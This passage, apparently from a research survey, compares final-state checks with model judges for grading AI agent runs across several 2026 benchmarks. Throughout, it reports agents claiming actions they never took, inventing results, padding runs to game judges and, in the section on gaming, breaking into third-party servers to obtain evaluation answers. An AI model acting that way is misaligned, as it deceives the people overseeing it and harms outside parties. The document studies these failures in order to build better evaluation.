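A small reward machine could track whether the agent had checked eligibility, as in the coffee example. Mohammadi's rule-based program detected all 50 refunds made without that check, but none of the 50 runs in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply, because the program's rules don't cover the reply's wording.

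CUARewardBench counts a step as correct if it makes the trajectory more likely to succeed, so the verdict on each step depends on how success is defined. The premature refund is a correct step if success means only reaching the right final state, and it is an error only if success also requires following the procedure.

A final-state check can also cover more than the requested change. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares databases field by field after simulated business tasks and looks for side effects such as duplicate tickets. Such a comparison could detect an unwanted message to the whole company, since the message still exists at the end. It couldn't detect the missing eligibility check unless the system logged such checks.

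### How often the verdicts differ

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for hidden violations on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They took the benchmark's own success verdicts and had GPT-5 judge the full records. To count as clean, a run had to follow policy, describe the policy and the data accurately, do what the agent said it had done, respect the user's wishes and answer the user's questions. These are the results for the shop:

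| Agent | Success on the benchmark | Success without violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Across both settings, 27% to 78% of an agent's successes contained a violation. The stricter standard moved Kimi ahead of Mistral. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't check the unflagged runs in the same way, so the judge may have missed other violations.

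The rate of violations depends heavily on which rules are counted. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found violations in 48 of them (83%). Many were formal, such as writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) searched 1,368 of that benchmark's shop runs for a more serious breach, opening product records before confirming the customer's identity. It found 17 cases (about 1%), 13 of them in runs that had received full marks.

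*AgentLens* (2026) identified 122 "lucky passes" by coding agents, in which an agent produced a correct patch through a poor process, for example with wasted work or too little testing. All eight models changed position when ranked by the quality of their successful runs instead of by pass rate. Process quality might matter to a developer deciding which agent to trust with the next task, but may not matter to a user who only needs the patch.

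Final-state checks also fail successful runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the scripts that grade OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, using runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found about 35 runs that the scripts had wrongly failed and none that they had wrongly passed. In one run, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", and the script rejected it because it accepted only listed names, such as "Mount Hua.jpg".

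### Choosing the better of two transcripts

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test judges with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of text transcripts from agents that use tools. Both transcripts in a pair attempt the same task, and the judge has to pick the better one. The pairs come from four families:

- Safety refusal (51 pairs): the agent should refuse a harmful request promptly, without refusing harmless ones.
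- Irrelevant or unavailable tools (275 pairs): the agent should answer directly or admit that it lacks the right tool.
- Complex planning (484 pairs): the agent has to carry out several connected subtasks and keep up with changes to the request.
- Error recovery (361 pairs): a tool fails, and the agent should find out why and try something different.

Seventy percent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by a range of models. The researchers made the rest by deliberately damaging trajectories, for example by dropping a budget limit or rewriting a few sentences of a good run while leaving its tool calls unchanged. Three model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its family. The researchers then paired higher-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if a separate comparison confirmed the order.

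Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But models supplied most of the labels, so the benchmark may contain some of their systematic errors.

General language models and reward models that write critiques compare both transcripts at once. They judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because some judges favour whichever transcript comes first. Other reward models score each transcript separately, and the higher score determines the choice, which random guessing would get right half the time.

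| Type of judge | Best model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Qwen-Plus | 70.0% |
| Reward model that gives a number | Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.2% |
| Reward model that writes a critique | RRM-32B | 66.5% |

No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on safety refusals, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on the hardest planning conversations, which is worse than guessing.

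The effect of length depends on how it is measured:

| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models that give a number |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Accuracy is highest for conversations of medium length, probably in part because short and long conversations contain different tasks. For example, the pairs about irrelevant tools average only 2.2 turns. The decline in accuracy with length is clearer when length is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. Several judges fell below 50% when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and those that read both transcripts at once declined most steeply. However, few pairs can be this long, because the longest single transcript has fewer than 30,000 tokens.

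Judges made some systematic errors. They often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered the question directly. They gave agents credit for finishing the original plan after the user had changed the request, and they treated repeating a failed call as a recovery. They also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of many harmless turns.

Even so, a judge that is right 70% of the time can be useful. On a separate test of tool use, choosing one of four attempts at random scored 49.3, choosing with Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

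### Judging from screenshots

Agents that operate a desktop leave a record of screenshots and clicks, which is harder to read than text. CUARewardBench contains 272 such trajectories from OSWorld, produced by seven agents and all shorter than 25 steps. Human annotators judged 139 of them successful and 133 failed, counting a run as a failure if the agent made unwanted changes that somebody would have to undo. They also labelled 346 steps as good or bad.

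The best single judge was GLM-4.5V, an open model. The researchers also built an ensemble that gives a verdict only when three combinations of model and prompt all agree. The shares without a verdict in this table follow from the published accuracy figures:

| What the judge assesses | Judge | "Good" verdicts that were right | "Bad" verdicts that were right | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | GLM-4.5V | 82.9% | 77.6% | 0% |
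| Whole trajectory | Unanimous ensemble | 89.8% | 93.3% | 35% |
| Single step | GLM-4.5V | 69.5% | 64.2% | 0% |
| Single step | Unanimous ensemble | 81.7% | 85.1% | 55% |

Single steps were harder to judge, partly because the annotators deliberately looked for bad steps that seemed reasonable and good steps that weren't obvious.

The researchers also analysed 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors on whole trajectories. In 36% of them, the model had the right information but reasoned badly, and in one case it changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In 30% it misread the screen, for example by missing that the last few characters of a line had no strikethrough. It misunderstood the agent's action in 17% and lacked knowledge of the software in 15%. The remaining error involved the file size that wasn't visible.

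Newer benchmarks use much longer runs. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people record themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions, with a median of 121 steps, and then swapped the instructions. The swapped recordings show competent work on the wrong request. In one of them, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon and then colouring and exporting it as requested. The table gives results for the 528 hardest cases:

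| Judge | Good runs accepted | Bad runs rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools to search the record | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.5, without tools | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Qwen. On the easier cases, most judges averaged above 85%. The main judges recognised unwanted side effects less often than any other type of failure. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run that completed a project-management task but also posted to an all-staff channel, against the instruction.

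Other recent results are more favourable. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for every step of long desktop runs and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model judged subgoal completion with 94.1% accuracy, close to the human figure of 95.6%. It did much worse at judging whether a step made progress or whether a subgoal was possible. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 graded 50 individual turns with detailed rubrics and agreed closely with human experts (κ = 0.85).

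The judge's design also affects how often it wrongly passes failed runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that writes a rubric before the judge sees the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each rubric item. The paper's judge wrongly passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, while two older judges wrongly passed at least 22% and at least 45%.

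### What judge errors do to a score

Sampling error shrinks as an evaluator collects more runs, but a judge's systematic errors do not. Suppose an agent truly succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts a share a of good runs and a share b of bad ones. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time on tasks like AgentHorizon's hard cases, its measured success rate would be 0.6 × 0.718 + 0.4 × 0.100 = 47% with GPT-5.5 with tools as the judge, and 0.6 × 0.938 + 0.4 × 0.385 = 72% with Qwen without tools. An evaluator who knows how often the judge passes successful runs and how often it passes failed ones can recover the true 60%, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new agent's runs.

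Testing a judge only on faulty runs can also be misleading. Mohammadi gave a small language model only the user's request and the agent's final reply, and it flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with faults that the reply didn't reveal. It couldn't have detected those faults, because the correct version of each run ended with the same reply, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags correct versions from the rate at which it flags faulty ones, which gave zero in this test.

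When the same model saw all the steps and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the invented promises. Mohammadi inserted four sentences, and the model caught one every time and the other three once in 42 attempts.

A judge's flags are also less reliable when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a judge that catches 86% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 3.6% of the correct ones will flag 43 faulty runs and about 34 correct ones, so about 44% of the flagged runs will be correct. Mohammadi's sample of 100 correct runs is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%.

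Judge errors also affect training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 human-labeled smartphone trajectories, then used several of them to train agents. The more accurate a judge was on the benchmark, the better the agent trained with it performed.

### Outcome grading or trajectory grading

One reason to check only the final state is that a script costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time. When Mohammadi reran a judge with the same model and prompt on newer software, its verdict changed on 111 of 400 runs. Price is becoming less of an obstacle, though. In OSWorld-Pro, human annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost less than a dollar per task.

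Checking the outcome also leaves the agent free to find its own method. Rosset and colleagues found that language models often write rubrics with requirements that nobody stated. Rigid rules can cause the same problem. When Mohammadi required the support desk's tools in a fixed order, the new rule flagged every run that had used the wrong tool, but also 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had broken none of the original rules.

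Grading the trajectory works better than checking the final state when the final state leaves out something important. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes told a user it would carry out an action and then never called the tool. A judge can also catch an agent that hits an error and invents a result instead of reporting the error. It can give partial credit on long tasks, where a final-state check gives zero whether the agent fails at the first subgoal or the ninth. Step grades can help with credit assignment in training, as MarsRL's separate rewards did.

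Agents can game both kinds of grading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into third-party servers to get the answers to an evaluation. A check of the answers alone would have passed them. A judge that favours effort can teach an agent to pad its runs with pointless tool calls. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges for related weaknesses, including a preference for longer trajectories and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist. Agents can also mislead a judge that trusts their account of what they did. Rosset and colleagues guard against this by scoring each run with and without the screenshots and looking for discrepancies.

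The evidence favours using both. A final-state check is the better test of whatever it can measure, and simple rules can cover known procedures such as the eligibility check. The judge is then needed only for questions that can't be coded, and people can review the runs on which the methods disagree.

### Whose interests the rubric represents

The choice of rubric also determines whose objections affect the score. Rosset and colleagues count an outcome as successful if a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that users will forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not buying a warranty they didn't ask for. *Fara-1.5* (2026) also protects users by rejecting training runs in which the agent should have asked for approval before acting but didn't.

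The rubric that Cao and colleagues use for τ-bench combines the user's wishes with the company's policy, and these can conflict. An airline agent that breaks the airline's rules by waiving a cancellation fee fails, even though it helps the passenger. The rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message mainly benefits the developer, and most users would never notice if the agent broke it.

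Third parties have the least protection. Plan-RewardBench covers them in its safety family, which gives the lowest score to an agent that helps with a harmful request, no matter how much the user wanted it. AgentHorizon tests only whether a run followed its instruction, and Lù and colleagues warn that a high score is therefore not enough to justify deploying an agent. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a table at a popular restaurant by booking five under false names and cancelling four at the last minute. The run would pass a rubric based on the instruction but fail one that counts harm to the restaurant and its other customers.

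How a rubric combines its items matters as much as the items themselves. Cao and colleagues multiply six pass-or-fail marks, so a single violation reduces the score to zero. Good service to the user therefore cannot make up for a breach of policy, but a badly worded explanation receives the same penalty as an unauthorised payment. They suggest weighting violations by severity.

Rosset and colleagues' process score instead adds up points, and Fara-1.5 accepts training runs that earn at least 80% of them. A run that loses 10% of the points because of a side effect would meet that threshold, although Fara-1.5's other checks might still reject it. Rosset and colleagues also judge the outcome separately as pass or fail, and a run with a side effect nearly always fails.

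Some evaluators base their rubrics on the user's request, which seldom mentions the people an agent might harm by accident. They therefore also search each run for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. That search can protect third parties only if the harm appears in the record and the judge recognises it.
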